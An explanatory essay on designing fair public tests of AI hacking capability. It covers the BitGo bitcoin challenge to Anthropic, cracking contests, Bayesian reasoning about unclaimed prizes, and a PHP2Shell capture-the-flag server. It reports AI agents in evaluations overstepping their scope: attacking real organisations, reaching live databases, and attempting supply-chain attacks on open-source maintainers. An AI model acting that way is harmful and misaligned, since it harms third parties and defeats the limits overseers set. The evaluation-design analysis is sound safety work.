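# Designing fair public tests of whether AI systems can carry out attacks

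## What is a public test of AI attack capability?

A public test of AI attack capability is a test, which outsiders can follow, of whether an AI system can break into a computer system. Attack capability is what the AI system can achieve against a computer system when it seriously tries, with stated tools, time and money. Governments, security firms and AI developers run such tests on purpose-built networks. Less formal tests arise when people argue about whether AI can hack, and someone offers a target and a prize to settle the matter.

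In the summer of 2026, Mike Belshe, chief executive of BitGo, which holds cryptocurrency for institutions, put 100 bitcoin (about $6 million) into a wallet, published its address and told the AI developer Anthropic to "go get it." According to IBTimes UK's *Bitgo CEO Challenges Anthropic To Steal $6M in Bitcoin*, he was responding to Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude models had got into real organisations' systems during security tests. He thought the disclosure reflected badly built test environments, good marketing, or both. Two days later, the coins were still there and Anthropic had not publicly replied.

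Public challenges of this sort predate today's AI systems. Reisinger's *John McAfee Will Give You $100K If You Crack His 'Unhackable' Crypto-Wallet* (2018) reported an offer of $100,000 to anyone who could break into a wallet device that the antivirus entrepreneur John McAfee was promoting. In December 2026 an engineer posting as EV_Trapper proposed a $250 million challenge to Cloudflare and seven other technology companies. One of its two tracks would test whether AI can recover a Bitcoin private key, the secret number that controls the coins. EconoTimes' *EV_Trapper Proposes $250 Million Bitcoin Cryptography Challenge* (2026) names no company that has accepted.

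### The basic terms

Suppose that a company sets up a practice server and wants to know whether an AI system can get into it.

The model is the trained program, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By itself, it only takes in text and produces text, so it can write the command that lists the services running on the practice server, but someone else has to run it. An agent is a model that acts in a loop, running the command, reading the result and picking the next step itself. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* similarly defines agents as models connected to tools and designed to act across many steps on their own.

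The harness is the software that connects the model to the server and gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. A model will probably get much further in a harness with a command line, a file for notes and permission to run for two days than in one that stops it after twenty commands. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that tests should measure the model, harness, tools and autonomy together, and that testing models in isolation understates the risk. Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells cyber-security work, so it has some interest in presenting the risk as larger. It still seems right about what to measure, because a result such as "Claude failed" is incomplete without a description of the harness.

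Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. For example, a public chatbot should refuse if a stranger asks it for a program to break into a hospital's records. Some developers partly relax these safeguards for security researchers they have checked. This is called vetted access.

A flaw is a mistake in software, and an exploit is a working method of using that mistake to gain access or control. If the practice server still accepts an old password after the user has changed it, that is a flaw, and a procedure that uses the old password to reach the administrator's files is an exploit. A zero-day exploit relies on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

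The usual evidence that an agent got in is a flag, a secret string placed in the target. The company writes forty random characters into a file that only the administrator can open. An agent that reports those characters has almost certainly reached the file, unless somebody leaked them.

The last element is the scope, the list of systems and actions that the owner has permitted a tester to touch or use. For example, a practice server may be in scope while the payroll system, the staff's mailboxes and the rest of the internet are not. An incomplete scope can contribute to unauthorised actions. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests new models, gave agents a security challenge with open internet access and some safety filters off, conditions that AISI's *Incident Report* calls deliberately permissive. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned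 action against real people or organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. One likely cause, according to the legal news service Out-Law, was that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet.

### Four questions that a challenge runs together

People tend to read a public challenge as a single question with a yes or a no at the end. There are at least four:

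1. Can the system carry out the attack when it seriously tries?
2. Will it do so for an ordinary user, with safeguards on?
3. Would it do so unasked?
4. Is this particular target secure?

GPT-6 Astra is a good example of how much the answers to the four questions can differ, because different testers have asked something like each of them about it.

The evidence that Astra can carry out attacks is strong but uneven. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with its safeguards off, Astra took over AISI's simulated company network in every completed run. It did less well against real products. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security firm that tests models for their developers, describes challenges in which Astra had to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium, 39% of the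 hard and none of those that Irregular calls elite. Its better result on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that the labels are rough. So even the plainest of the four questions, whether a model can carry out attacks, needs a separate answer for each kind of attack.

OpenAI's own danger threshold concerns the same question. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and build working zero-day exploits across many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. The definition does not depend on whether the model would refuse.

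Ordinary users first encounter a model's refusals. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, which use prompts written to talk a model past its safeguards. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI chose the prompts and produced the figures itself, and Astra still doesn't refuse about one request in twelve, which matters if an attacker can keep asking. OpenAI says it also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk. Refusal rates don't measure capability, so someone who pointed the public version of Astra at a server and got a refusal would learn something about OpenAI's filters but not whether Astra could break in.

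Tests can also reveal conduct that nobody requested. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that independent tests of Astra found scope violations. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the real victim will later install. Such a result is evidence of an agent's disposition, which need not follow its ability. A mediocre agent might often exceed its scope while a very capable one stays strictly within it.

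The word "unasked" should also be used carefully. In the incidents that provoked Belshe, the testers had told Claude that it was inside a closed exercise, and by Anthropic's account it mistook the outside systems for part of that exercise. It had been asked to attack, and it hit the wrong target. That seems to me a different failing from knowingly crossing a boundary, even if the organisation attacked would see little difference.

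A test can also provide evidence about the target. Astra failed to solve Irregular's elite challenges, which is some evidence that those products are hard to break, at least for that agent in the time it had, but little evidence of what a better-funded attacker could do. A successful attack may show more about the target's weak security than the attacker's skill, as when a teenager gets into a server with a leaked password.

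Belshe's challenge shifted from one of these questions to another. Anthropic's disclosure concerned agents that reached ordinary systems outside a test. In one incident, Claude found exposed services, recovered credentials and got into a live database. BitGo's wallets split the authority to sign a payment among several independent keys, so no single stolen credential is enough. An agent could easily break into a database like that one and still fail to compromise a BitGo wallet. IBTimes UK notes that Belshe never claimed BitGo's platform was impossible to compromise.

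### Four formats, and what each one controls

In a posted-target test, such as the BitGo wallet, the owner publishes an address and invites people to break in, but decides little else about the test. This format is cheap, and with a cryptocurrency wallet the outcome is unusually easy to check because the public ledger records any movement of the coins. The organiser controls the target and the prize, but not who tries, which model or harness they use, or how long they spend, and may never find out whether anyone tried.

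A bug bounty also pays strangers for breaking things. The owner of a system makes a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws and publishes a scope and rules of conduct, usually with a promise not to take legal action against people who keep to them. These terms give researchers permission to test the system. Claims also get some checking, since the owner will want to reproduce a flaw before paying for it. McAfee's $100,000 offer was called a bounty, but it was a dare meant to prove a device "unhackable". Even a well-run bounty cannot yield a success rate, because researchers report the flaws they find and hardly ever report the attempts in which an agent found nothing.

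Unlike both of those, organised contests give every team the same targets and the same time limit. In a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), the organisers plant flags in their own targets and score each team by the flags it recovers. *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, by the security auditing firm OtterSec, describes a variant called attack/defence. Every team runs a copy of the same vulnerable service on its own server and tries to steal flags from the others while repairing its own copy. The organisers divide the game into short rounds and award points in each for stealing flags and for keeping the service running, so a team that switches off its server to protect itself misses out on points.

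Contests often don't show how much of a team's score came from the AI, how much from the people working with it, and how much from what the team could spend. Another problem, according to OtterSec, is that when AI systems come close to the maximum score, the remaining differences between teams may come down to luck or to who could buy more tokens, the units of text by which developers charge for a model's work.

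A closed cyber range is a closed network of practice machines built to be attacked. It gives testers the most control because they decide the starting position, the tools, the budget, the number of runs and whether the safeguards are on. They can also keep a complete activity log, a time-stamped record of what the model, its tools, the network and the target did. When they publish the results, outsiders get cleaner success rates than the other formats can offer.

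Testers have to make sure that an environment they intend to be closed stays closed. Anthropic's three incidents happened because its testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly left practice environments connected to the internet. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its own July incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that most testing could resume in October, with tighter control of internet access and real-time monitoring of runs.

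The drawbacks of this control are that the public has to trust the tester's account and that the result is about a network no business actually runs. Ranges also become outdated quickly. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its hardest one, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Fixed tests in general have this problem. David Slater, co-founder of a firm that tests its clients' systems by attacking them with AI, said that his agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks (Constantin, *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, 2026). He has a product to advertise, but AISI's experience is consistent with his claim.

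### What "fair" means

Three parties can have a grievance about a test of this kind, and they do not want the same things.

For the AI developer, a test is fair if the system had a real chance to succeed and nothing is wrongly counted as a failure. The target must be beatable, which organisers can prove with a reference solution, an attack they already know works. The harness and budget must suit the task. Organisers must record refusals separately from failed attempts. The developer can also object if people read too much into a success. AISI, for example, says that its results with safeguards disabled do not reflect how the models perform in public use.

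The target's owner is entitled to consent to the test, know its scope, stop it, and learn of any flaw before the public does. If the owner has deliberately weakened a system so that there is something to find, public reports should not portray the company as insecure because of it.

Readers of the result are the easiest party to forget because they are not present for the test. They need to know which of the four questions the test addressed, how many attempts succeeded and how many failed, and who paid for it. They also need a reason to believe the account, and the best one is that a referee, a party with no stake in the result, ran or checked the test.

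These demands conflict. A complete activity log would be the best evidence a reader could have, but it might also contain a working exploit against the owner's system. A referee can ease this conflict by reading the whole log and publishing a summary, though readers then have to place a little trust in the referee. The developer will also want a generous time limit, while an owner with a live business will want the test to end quickly. There is no similar remedy for this disagreement, so the parties have to negotiate the time limit before the test starts.

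By late 2026 AI agents had completed multi-step attacks in official tests and had reached real systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to figures in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median cost of a successful attack on AISI's range was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. There is now little doubt that AI can hack, so the questions worth testing publicly are which attacks it can carry out, at what cost and how reliably.

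## What does it show if nobody breaks into a posted target?

An untouched target is weak evidence that AI systems cannot break in, because it would look the same if no capable system had ever tried. The strength of that evidence depends mostly on what people know about the attempts, and they know almost nothing about attempts on the BitGo wallet.

### The BitGo challenge

Mike Belshe is better placed than most to doubt hacking claims. He helped develop HTTP/2, a protocol that browsers and websites use to exchange data, and was one of the first ten engineers on Google's Chrome browser. He told Bitcoin News that he had once tried and failed to hack Bitcoin, which helped persuade him to take it seriously. Cryptoast's *BitGo défie Anthropic* (2026) reports that in June 2026 he helped debunk a viral rumour that one of Anthropic's Mythos models had compromised classified government systems.

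On 30 July, Anthropic published its account of how Claude had broken into three real organisations. The BitGo wallet received 100 bitcoin the next day, and Belshe posted its address on X on 1 August. He wrote that Anthropic should give up its "we created a hacking monster" games and "do it for real."

Belshe held that moving money out of a working custody system would show much more than the incidents had. BTC-ECHO's *KI soll Bitcoin-Wallet mit 100 BTC hacken* points out that Claude had not needed to defeat any cryptography or a professionally secured wallet in those incidents. Belshe was right, but if nobody moves the coins, that does not show that AI systems are unable to break in.

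Assodigitale's *BitGo sfida Claude con 100 Bitcoin* found no sign that Anthropic had accepted the challenge or that the two companies had agreed on a test. A few days after the post, NDTV reported that the coins were still untouched. In October, Singh (2026) mentioned the challenge again in *BitGo CEO Mike Belshe Rejects Claim That AI Can Break Bitcoin*, without a fresh check of the balance.

By then the argument had moved beyond one company's wallets to the mathematics that protects all of Bitcoin. On 7 October Justin Drake, a researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, warned that AI might break the signature schemes behind both Bitcoin and Ethereum, "in the worst case in months not years." *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?* (Stone, 2026) contrasts his warning with the view of Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at the exchange Coinbase, who saw no evidence that the mathematics had weakened.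 By 8 October Belshe had also rejected the idea that AI would break Bitcoin's cryptography, although he agreed that the industry should start protecting wallets against quantum computers.

The dispute resumed in December, when US agencies said that AI models had solved some previously unsolved mathematical problems, with implications for cryptography. The Block's *Elon Musk says Bitcoin is safe 'for now' as cryptography concerns spread* (2026) reports that the agencies also said the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Bitcoin fell from almost $60,000 to just under $51,000, cutting the value of 100 coins by roughly $900,000. Roberts (2026), in *Coinbase CEO declares Code Red*, found no evidence that anyone had cracked Bitcoin's encryption.

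### Why an address is not a way in

An address lets people pay into a wallet, much as an account number lets them pay into a bank account. Paying out requires a valid digital signature, which can only be made with a private key. The owner's software calculates a public key from the private key, and everyone else can use the public key to check the signature. Nobody has shown a practical way to calculate a private key from a Bitcoin public key.

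Most types of address don't reveal the public key. Singh explains that they contain a hash of it, a short fingerprint that is easy to calculate and impractical to reverse. The public key usually appears on the ledger only when the owner first spends. Stone cites an estimate that about 6.26 million bitcoin, or 31% of the supply, sit at addresses whose public keys are already visible. A wallet that has only received coins is probably not among them. So even someone who had made the mathematical breakthrough that Drake fears probably couldn't have used it on Belshe's wallet, at least until he spent from it.

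BitGo's Bitcoin wallets also generally need signatures from two of three keys. According to Cryptoast, the client holds two keys and BitGo holds the third, so BitGo cannot move a client's money alone. Belshe's post identified the wallet as a BitGo one but, as Assodigitale notes, did not give its exact set-up or explain how its keys were created. It is also unclear who counts as the client, since BitGo's own chief executive put up the coins.

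An attacker would therefore have to go after whatever holds or uses the keys. That could mean stealing two of them, breaking into a system that signs payments, or deceiving the people who approve them. Such thefts happen. BitGo says in its stock-market prospectus that it cannot guarantee its wallets against hacking, and cites the theft of $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, in which the attackers compromised a cold wallet (one whose keys the owner keeps offline). But any such attack has to start with particular computers or employees, and Belshe's post identified none. Someone who posts a server's address at least gives attackers a machine they can send requests to.

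### What an untouched wallet leaves unknown

The biggest unknown is whether any capable system tried. The ledger records payments, so it would look the same after a thousand failed attempts as after none. There is reason to suspect that Anthropic, at least, did not try. Assodigitale reports that Anthropic had stopped its evaluations on 23 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. It is unlikely to have had Claude attack another firm's live systems a few days later because of a post on X.

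If other people tried, outsiders don't know what access and budget they had. Someone who asked a public chatbot to empty the wallet would probably have got a refusal, and someone who gave an agent one evening and $50 would have learned very little by failing. Crypto Valley Journal's *NSA guidance deepens concern over quantum risk for Bitcoin* (2026) describes research closer to a serious attempt, in which Anthropic's Frontier Red Team used Claude Mythos Preview to develop an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The work took around 60 hours and about $100,000 in model usage. The attack cut the expected effort of breaking the HAWK-256 version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million, though it affected no systems in real use.

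It is also doubtful whether trying was lawful. Belshe invited Anthropic to take the coins but did not say whether it could break into BitGo's computers, trick BitGo's employees or attack its suppliers to get them. The post also did not mention BitGo's 5,133 clients, for whom it held $81.6 billion at the end of 2025, according to Cryptoast. A careful researcher would want clearer permission. Developers trust careful researchers with their least restricted models, so the people with access to those models may not have tried.

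The post also doesn't rule out that the keys sat on devices with no network connection. If they did, an agent working over the internet might have been unable to reach them, however good it was at attacking computers.

A successful attacker might also have kept quiet. Someone who had found a way into BitGo's signing systems would have had to weigh 100 bitcoin against the rest of what BitGo holds, which is worth about 13,000 times as much. Taking the prize from the wallet would have been public, so it would have warned BitGo and probably closed the way in. An attacker who had broken the mathematics might have found that the stolen coins lost most of their value once people realised how they had been taken. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya, whom Stone quotes, imagines a thief who avoids this problem by emptying a famous wallet, betting on a fall in the price and then announcing the theft.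 So some attackers would have a reason to publicise their success, but perhaps only after placing such a bet.

Honest people also hold back discoveries. In December Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, said he had been briefed on something important and could not yet share all the details. The National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, cited confidential reports from AI companies about mathematical discoveries that affect some cryptographic systems now in use. According to Crypto Valley Journal, the agency did not name an algorithm or Bitcoin. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, complained that the researchers should have published openly. None of this is evidence that anyone can empty a Bitcoin wallet, but people who make important discoveries evidently don't always tell the public straight away, and a public challenge depends on their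 doing so.

### The inference in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a sense of how little the untouched wallet should change anyone's mind. Let *a* be the chance that a capable system, if there is one, made a serious attempt, and *s* the chance that such an attempt succeeds. Then

P(unclaimed | capable) = 1 − a·s

Assume also that the prize always stays unclaimed if the system is not capable. This leaves out human thieves and dishonest employees, who might take the coins whatever AI systems can do. Someone who starts with a probability *p* that the system is capable should then end with

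P(capable | unclaimed) = p(1 − a·s) / [p(1 − a·s) + (1 − p)]

Suppose the prior is 50%, a = 0.02 and s = 0.5. Then a·s is 0.01, so the prize would go unclaimed 99% of the time even if the system were capable. The formula gives 0.495 / 0.995, or 49.7%, so the untouched wallet lowers the estimate by about a quarter of a percentage point.

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for the BitGo wallet. A reader who thinks a 2% chance of a serious attempt is too low can use another figure. If observers know that *n* independent attempts took place, (1 − s)^n replaces 1 − a·s. Every row of the table starts from 50%.

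| What observers know about the attempts | Chance that each attempt succeeds, if the system is capable | Probability that the system is capable, after nobody claims the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 2% chance that there was one | 0.5 | 49.7% |
| 50% chance that there was one | 0.5 | 42.9% |
| One certainly took place | 0.5 | 33.3% |
| One certainly took place | 0.05 | 48.7% |
| Ten certainly took place | 0.05 | 37.5% |
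| Ten certainly took place | 0.5 | 0.1% |

Ten known failures can nearly settle the question, but only if a capable system would have had a good chance of succeeding each time. If the target is so hard that even a capable system succeeds once in twenty tries, ten failures leave the question fairly open. The attempts must also be independent. Ten runs of the same model in the same harness may all miss the same flaw, in which case they provide little more evidence than a single attempt and leave the estimate nearer 33% than 0.1%.

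Secrecy weakens the inference further. If an attacker who succeeds reveals it only with probability *r*, the chance that the prize goes unclaimed rises to 1 − a·s·r. For one known attempt with s = 0.5 and r = 0.5, the final estimate is 42.9% instead of 33.3%.

The formula also suggests that a known attempt, even an informal one, can be worth more than months without a reported success. Belshe, a competent engineer, made a real attempt to hack Bitcoin and failed. EV_Trapper, who proposed the $250 million challenge, said that tests of leading AI models had shown no evidence that they could recover Bitcoin private keys. This is the right sort of evidence to offer, but EconoTimes reports it without the number of attempts or what they cost, so nobody can put it into the formula.

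### Schneier's case against cracking contests

Security researchers made much the same point long before AI agents existed. In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, Schneier (1998) criticised companies that offered a prize for breaking their product and then treated the lack of a winner as proof that it was secure. He gave three reasons why such contests seldom produce useful data.

The rules of these contests are usually unfair. Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the secret, and they count partial results, such as an attack that is too slow to use but shows that the design is weaker than advertised. Contest organisers often withhold the design and recognise only one kind of win. In the mid-1980s, the designers of an encryption algorithm called FEAL published an encrypted file and offered a prize to the first person to recover the original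 text. Cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly, using differential and linear cryptanalysis among other methods, but nobody won the contest. Those two methods generally need many messages in both plain and encrypted form, and the contestants had only the encrypted file.

Schneier also objected that nobody controls the analysis in a contest. If ten people each spend 100 hours on it, they might do 1,000 hours of different work or all repeat the same 100 hours of work, and they might also be incompetent.

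His remaining objection was that prizes are poor incentives. At $125 an hour, which he considered a conservative rate for a competent analyst, $10,000 paid for two weeks of work, not enough time even to read the code. The analyst might find nothing, lose to somebody faster or discover that the company would not pay. Good analysts could do better by taking paid work or studying a system they could publish a paper about.

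A reply on the cypherpunks mailing list, *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, added a fourth reason, that "a breaker is not likely to tell". Some people skilled enough to win would rather wait to use what they had learned until the product was on sale, when it would be worth far more than the prize.

Schneier approved of some contests. He liked the RSA challenges, which asked people to factor large numbers or find encryption keys by trying every possibility, because researchers already cared about those problems and the contests drew attention to them. He also considered the AES competition fair, in which the US government chose a new standard cipher from fifteen candidates that outsiders could study for years. For Twofish, his own team's cipher, he offered $10,000 for the best critical analysis by an outsider. The design was fully public, and nobody had to achieve a particular kind of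 break to win. He thought trust in a system should depend on how much analysis it has had, and that a contest is useful only so far as it adds to that analysis.

AI weakens the part of this argument about the expense of experts' time, because agents can be cheap. The median successful attack on AISI's hardened practice network cost a few hundred dollars. Belshe's prize was also very large by Schneier's standards. At $125 an hour, $6 million pays for 48,000 hours, or about 23 years of one person's full-time work, so money alone probably did not keep people away from the wallet. But the objection about uncontrolled analysis has become more serious, because it is now easy to run the same agent a thousand times and mistake the result for a thousand separate attempts.

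### Telegram and Bitfi

The messaging app Telegram ran a cracking contest in the winter of 2013–14. According to The Next Web's *Secure messaging app Telegram offers $200,000 to the first person* (2013), an entrant had to intercept a daily message between Telegram's backer, Pavel Durov, and his brother Nikolai, recover a secret email address from it, and email that address with details of the method.

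Nobody won Telegram's winter 2013-2014 security contest. According to Telegram's *Security Contest Winter 2013-2014 FAQ*, the goal was to decipher intercepted traffic. Contestants could also send altered data to the server. But Telegram promised tools for more complicated active attacks, in which the attacker interferes with a conversation as well as listening to it, only if nobody had won by March 2014. A government or a corrupt employee who controlled Telegram's servers would not have had to wait for those tools.

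Telegram (2014) then announced a second contest, with a $300,000 prize and much better terms. Contestants could now act as the Telegram server and decide what data each side of the conversation received. A winner had to supply logs of the successful session and a detailed explanation of the attack. Telegram also promised to release the encryption keys at the end so people could check that the contest had been fair.

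The new terms still excluded some realistic attacks. Telegram specified that the two simulated users performed every recommended security check, compared their keys over an independent channel and stopped accepting messages if any check failed. Real users may well skip those steps, and a real attacker can also attack the phone on which someone reads the messages. Telegram announced in *Crypto Contest Ends* that this contest had no winner either. That result deserves more weight than the earlier one because contestants had more freedom to attack, but it does not show how many skilled people took part or how long they spent.

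Telegram's permanent bug bounty relies less on an arbitrary definition of winning, because it pays for any report that leads to a change in the app's code or configuration.

The Bitfi bounty shows how much can depend on the definition of a win. Under the terms Reisinger described, a contestant bought a wallet with coins already on it and had to get them out without knowing how to open it. The prize later rose from $100,000 to $250,000. About a week after the challenge, according to CNET's *John McAfee's 'unhackable' crypto-wallet allegedly hacked a week after challenge*, a Dutch hacker known as OverSoft claimed to have root access, which normally means full administrative control of a device. OverSoft also said that a wallet with altered software still connected normally to Bitfi's online dashboard. McAfee replied that this didn't count because nobody had taken the money, while OverSoft called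 the bounty "a sham".

Both could be right about the facts. Opening a Bitfi wallet required a secret phrase that the owner had created. A thief who could alter the software might return the wallet and wait for the owner to type the phrase. This could not happen in the original contest, because nobody who knew the phrase would use the contestant's wallet. Bitfi seems to have noticed the gap, since it offered a second bounty for an attack in which somebody takes a device, modifies it and gives it back. That prize was $10,000, compared with $250,000 for the less realistic attack in the original contest.

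### A safe product and a weak attacker

Belshe wanted to show that an attacker was weak. That is harder to do with a posted target than showing that a product is safe, which was Telegram and Bitfi's aim. The objections to cracking contests apply to both aims.

If a company says that its product is safe, one break by anyone refutes the claim, so it makes some sense to invite the whole world to try. But a claim about Claude depends on what Claude did. If a thousand people had attacked the wallet with other companies' models and failed, that would have been some evidence about BitGo's security but hardly any about Claude.

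A company that wants to prove its product safe should post the strongest version that customers can buy. But a very strong target is a poor test of whether an attacker is weak, since most capable attackers would fail too. Lowering *s* from 0.5 to 0.05 has this effect in the calculation above.

An untouched wallet is therefore consistent with both weak AI and strong custody. BitGo sells custody, so it benefits from the challenge under either reading, and even if nobody tried. Schneier thought that most cracking contests were publicity for the sponsor. Belshe may still have been sincere, and he did risk a lot of money, but such incentives are a reason to be wary when an organiser explains why nobody broke in.

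### What the wallet did well

Posted targets have some advantages that are hard to reproduce in official tests. Belshe put about $6 million at risk, and few people would do that for a claim they didn't believe. Because he knows so much about BitGo's wallets, his confidence is some evidence that they are hard to rob, but it is weaker evidence about what Claude can do.

The target was also a working product, so nobody could have dismissed a successful attack as one that only worked on a practice network. IBTimes UK found no public evidence that any AI system had independently compromised an institutional custody platform, so a success would also have been new.

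Neither BitGo nor Anthropic could have hidden a theft from the public ledger, although the ledger does not show who moved coins or how. On 2 December somebody moved 200 bitcoin out of four wallets dormant for 17 years, which added to fears about Bitcoin's security. The coins went to a more modern wallet, which Roberts took as a sign that a long-standing owner wanted better protection.

A confirmed theft by an AI system would have been far more informative than an untouched balance, because only a system capable of stealing the coins could have taken them. Real money and a public ledger would also be useful in a fairer wallet test, in which BitGo and a developer agreed beforehand who would attack, with what tools and for how long.

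## What does it show if somebody does break in?

A break-in proves that an attacker could beat the target. By itself, it does not show whether a person or an AI system did the work, how much one helped the other, or how often the attack would succeed again. In October 2026 a hacker won "Steal My Bitcoin", a public challenge that its organiser had set up partly to find out what AI could do for unskilled attackers. The win showed that the server was vulnerable, but almost nothing about AI. At about the same time, the security firm Hacktron tested five AI models on the same flaws and learned much more, although its test also had weaknesses.

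### The PHP2Shell flaws and Pavur's server

PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in the core of PHP, a programming language that roughly 70% of websites use. The flaws can let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. Both arise when PHP fails partway through a request, for example because it has run out of memory, and later relies on data that the failure left in a bad state. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026), the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but had found neither a way to exploit it nor a fix. Researchers at the security firm Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's tools on 30 July 2026, and one of them found an exploitable flaw on 11 August. The foundation released fixed versions on 21 October, a day earlier than planned, because details had leaked.

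The news caused alarm, but James Pavur, a security researcher, struggled to find a report of any specific website that attackers had broken into. In *Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com*, Pavur (2026) says he wanted to find out whether anyone could exploit PHP2Shell outside a laboratory, and whether relatively unskilled attackers could do it with AI and PHP's source code.

He rented a server for $2.50 a month, had OpenAI's coding agent Codex build a web page, and installed PHP 8.4.26, the last version before the fix. A file on the server held the flag, which he believed was the private key to a wallet containing about $500 in bitcoin. Only one program, `print-flag`, could read that file, so an attacker had to gain enough control of the server to run it. On the front page of *Steal my Bitcoin*, he offered the wallet to the first person to get the key, without asking entrants whether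 they had used AI.

On 24 October Pavur posted the link on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. It reached the front page within an hour, and the server became so busy that he could not stay connected to it. Donations meanwhile increased the prize. The site recorded a win at 15:47 UTC on 25 October, after 19.28 hours, when the pot was worth $2,021.22, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bitcoin reward offered to anyone who could break into an unpatched server*. The winner goes by KillaBoi.

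However, Pavur had put the wrong key on the server, so the key KillaBoi recovered did not open the advertised wallet. Cybernews' *Researcher hacks into “Steal My Bitcoin” server in PHP security test* reports that Pavur confirmed the breach in his logs and sent the prize himself. His log of the `print-flag` program was small and essentially complete. Two entrants had triggered the program, but only KillaBoi got anything useful from it.

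The public ledger is usually the main advantage of a cryptocurrency prize, but in this case a stranger watching the advertised wallet would have concluded that nobody had broken in. The public had to rely on Pavur's reading of his own logs, though he had little reason to invent a winner, since he had to pay the prize. KillaBoi also published technical notes, which other researchers can check.

### Why 19.28 hours is not an attack time

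At first the server offered only a static page, which it could send to visitors without running any PHP. The vulnerable code never ran then, so nobody could have exploited it. The recorded time therefore doesn't measure how long an unpatched PHP server survives on the open internet.

Sources differ on how long this lasted. Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*, whose author attempted the challenge, puts it at roughly the first ten hours, which would leave about nine before the recorded win. Cybernews reports that a usable PHP page seems to have appeared only about three hours before the win. The flaw was therefore reachable for either about half of the recorded time or less than a sixth of it. Hacktron adds that KillaBoi ran code on the server "fairly early" but recovered a key that did not match, so the recorded win may not have been the first break-in.

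According to Hacktron, the challenge had gone viral as supposed proof that PHP2Shell was overhyped. But for hours, no attacker could have used PHP2Shell against that server. Pavur could have found the problem by trying a reference solution before he posted the link.

Other players were another obstacle. Pavur logged more than 13 million requests in about ten hours. His hosting company took the site down twice, once because it suspected an attack meant to overwhelm the server. PHP also crashed about 2,075 times in a way that can result from failed attempts at this sort of exploit or from other bugs. Each crash could interrupt somebody else's attack, so an entrant's chances depended partly on what thousands of strangers were doing at the time.

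The records also have gaps. The server could hold about 80 megabytes of web logs, and during the first few hours it filled that space roughly every four minutes. Detailed records of requests cover only about 600 of the challenge's 1,600 minutes. The surviving figures are rough, too. Thirteen million requests in 600 minutes is an average of about 21,700 a minute, which is hard to reconcile with the peak of "over 18,000" that Pavur also gives.

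### What the win established

The win does answer Pavur's first question. KillaBoi exploited PHP2Shell, rather than another mistake in the set-up, over an ordinary internet connection. Later evidence supports this. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added both flaws to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use. A researcher at the AI company Perplexity also recorded attackers running code on his honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to attract attacks.

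One successful attack does not mean that the next server would be as easy to break into. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains that the attacker has to know the exact version and build of PHP. KillaBoi also tailored his exploit to Pavur's configuration, which was unusual. Pavur used a small server that comes with PHP for developers to test their work, and Hacktron calls the set-up "deeply unrealistic".

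Pavur answered his second question, about unskilled attackers with AI, with "Not yet." He reasons that tens of thousands of people tried and only one succeeded. This is better evidence than the BitGo wallet provides, because many attempts certainly took place. During the ten hours with good logs, around 20,000 internet addresses did more than visit the home page.

But one in 20,000 is not a success rate for unskilled people using AI. The 20,000 are internet addresses, and one entrant can use many addresses, while a whole office can share one. Nobody knows how many entrants used AI, which models they had, or how many gave up when a chatbot refused to help. Some attacked while only the static page was up, and the overloaded server cut short other entrants' good attacks. "Not yet" may still be correct, but the challenge supports it less than you would expect from the number of entrants.

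### Did AI break in?

Neither Pavur's statement of his results nor Cybernews' report says whether KillaBoi used AI. His own notes might answer this, but readers would have only his word for it unless records of the prompts and commands supported it.

There are some reasons to suspect that AI helped. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* relays a WIRED report in which Sagi Tzadik, a researcher at the security firm Wiz, said the bug had gone unaddressed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one." At least two other people who worked on the challenge used AI models. But the same report credits Calif's first exploits to both AI tools and human expertise. By the time of the challenge, a skilled person could also start from public technical details, which is much easier than finding the flaw. None of this is evidence about what KillaBoi himself did.

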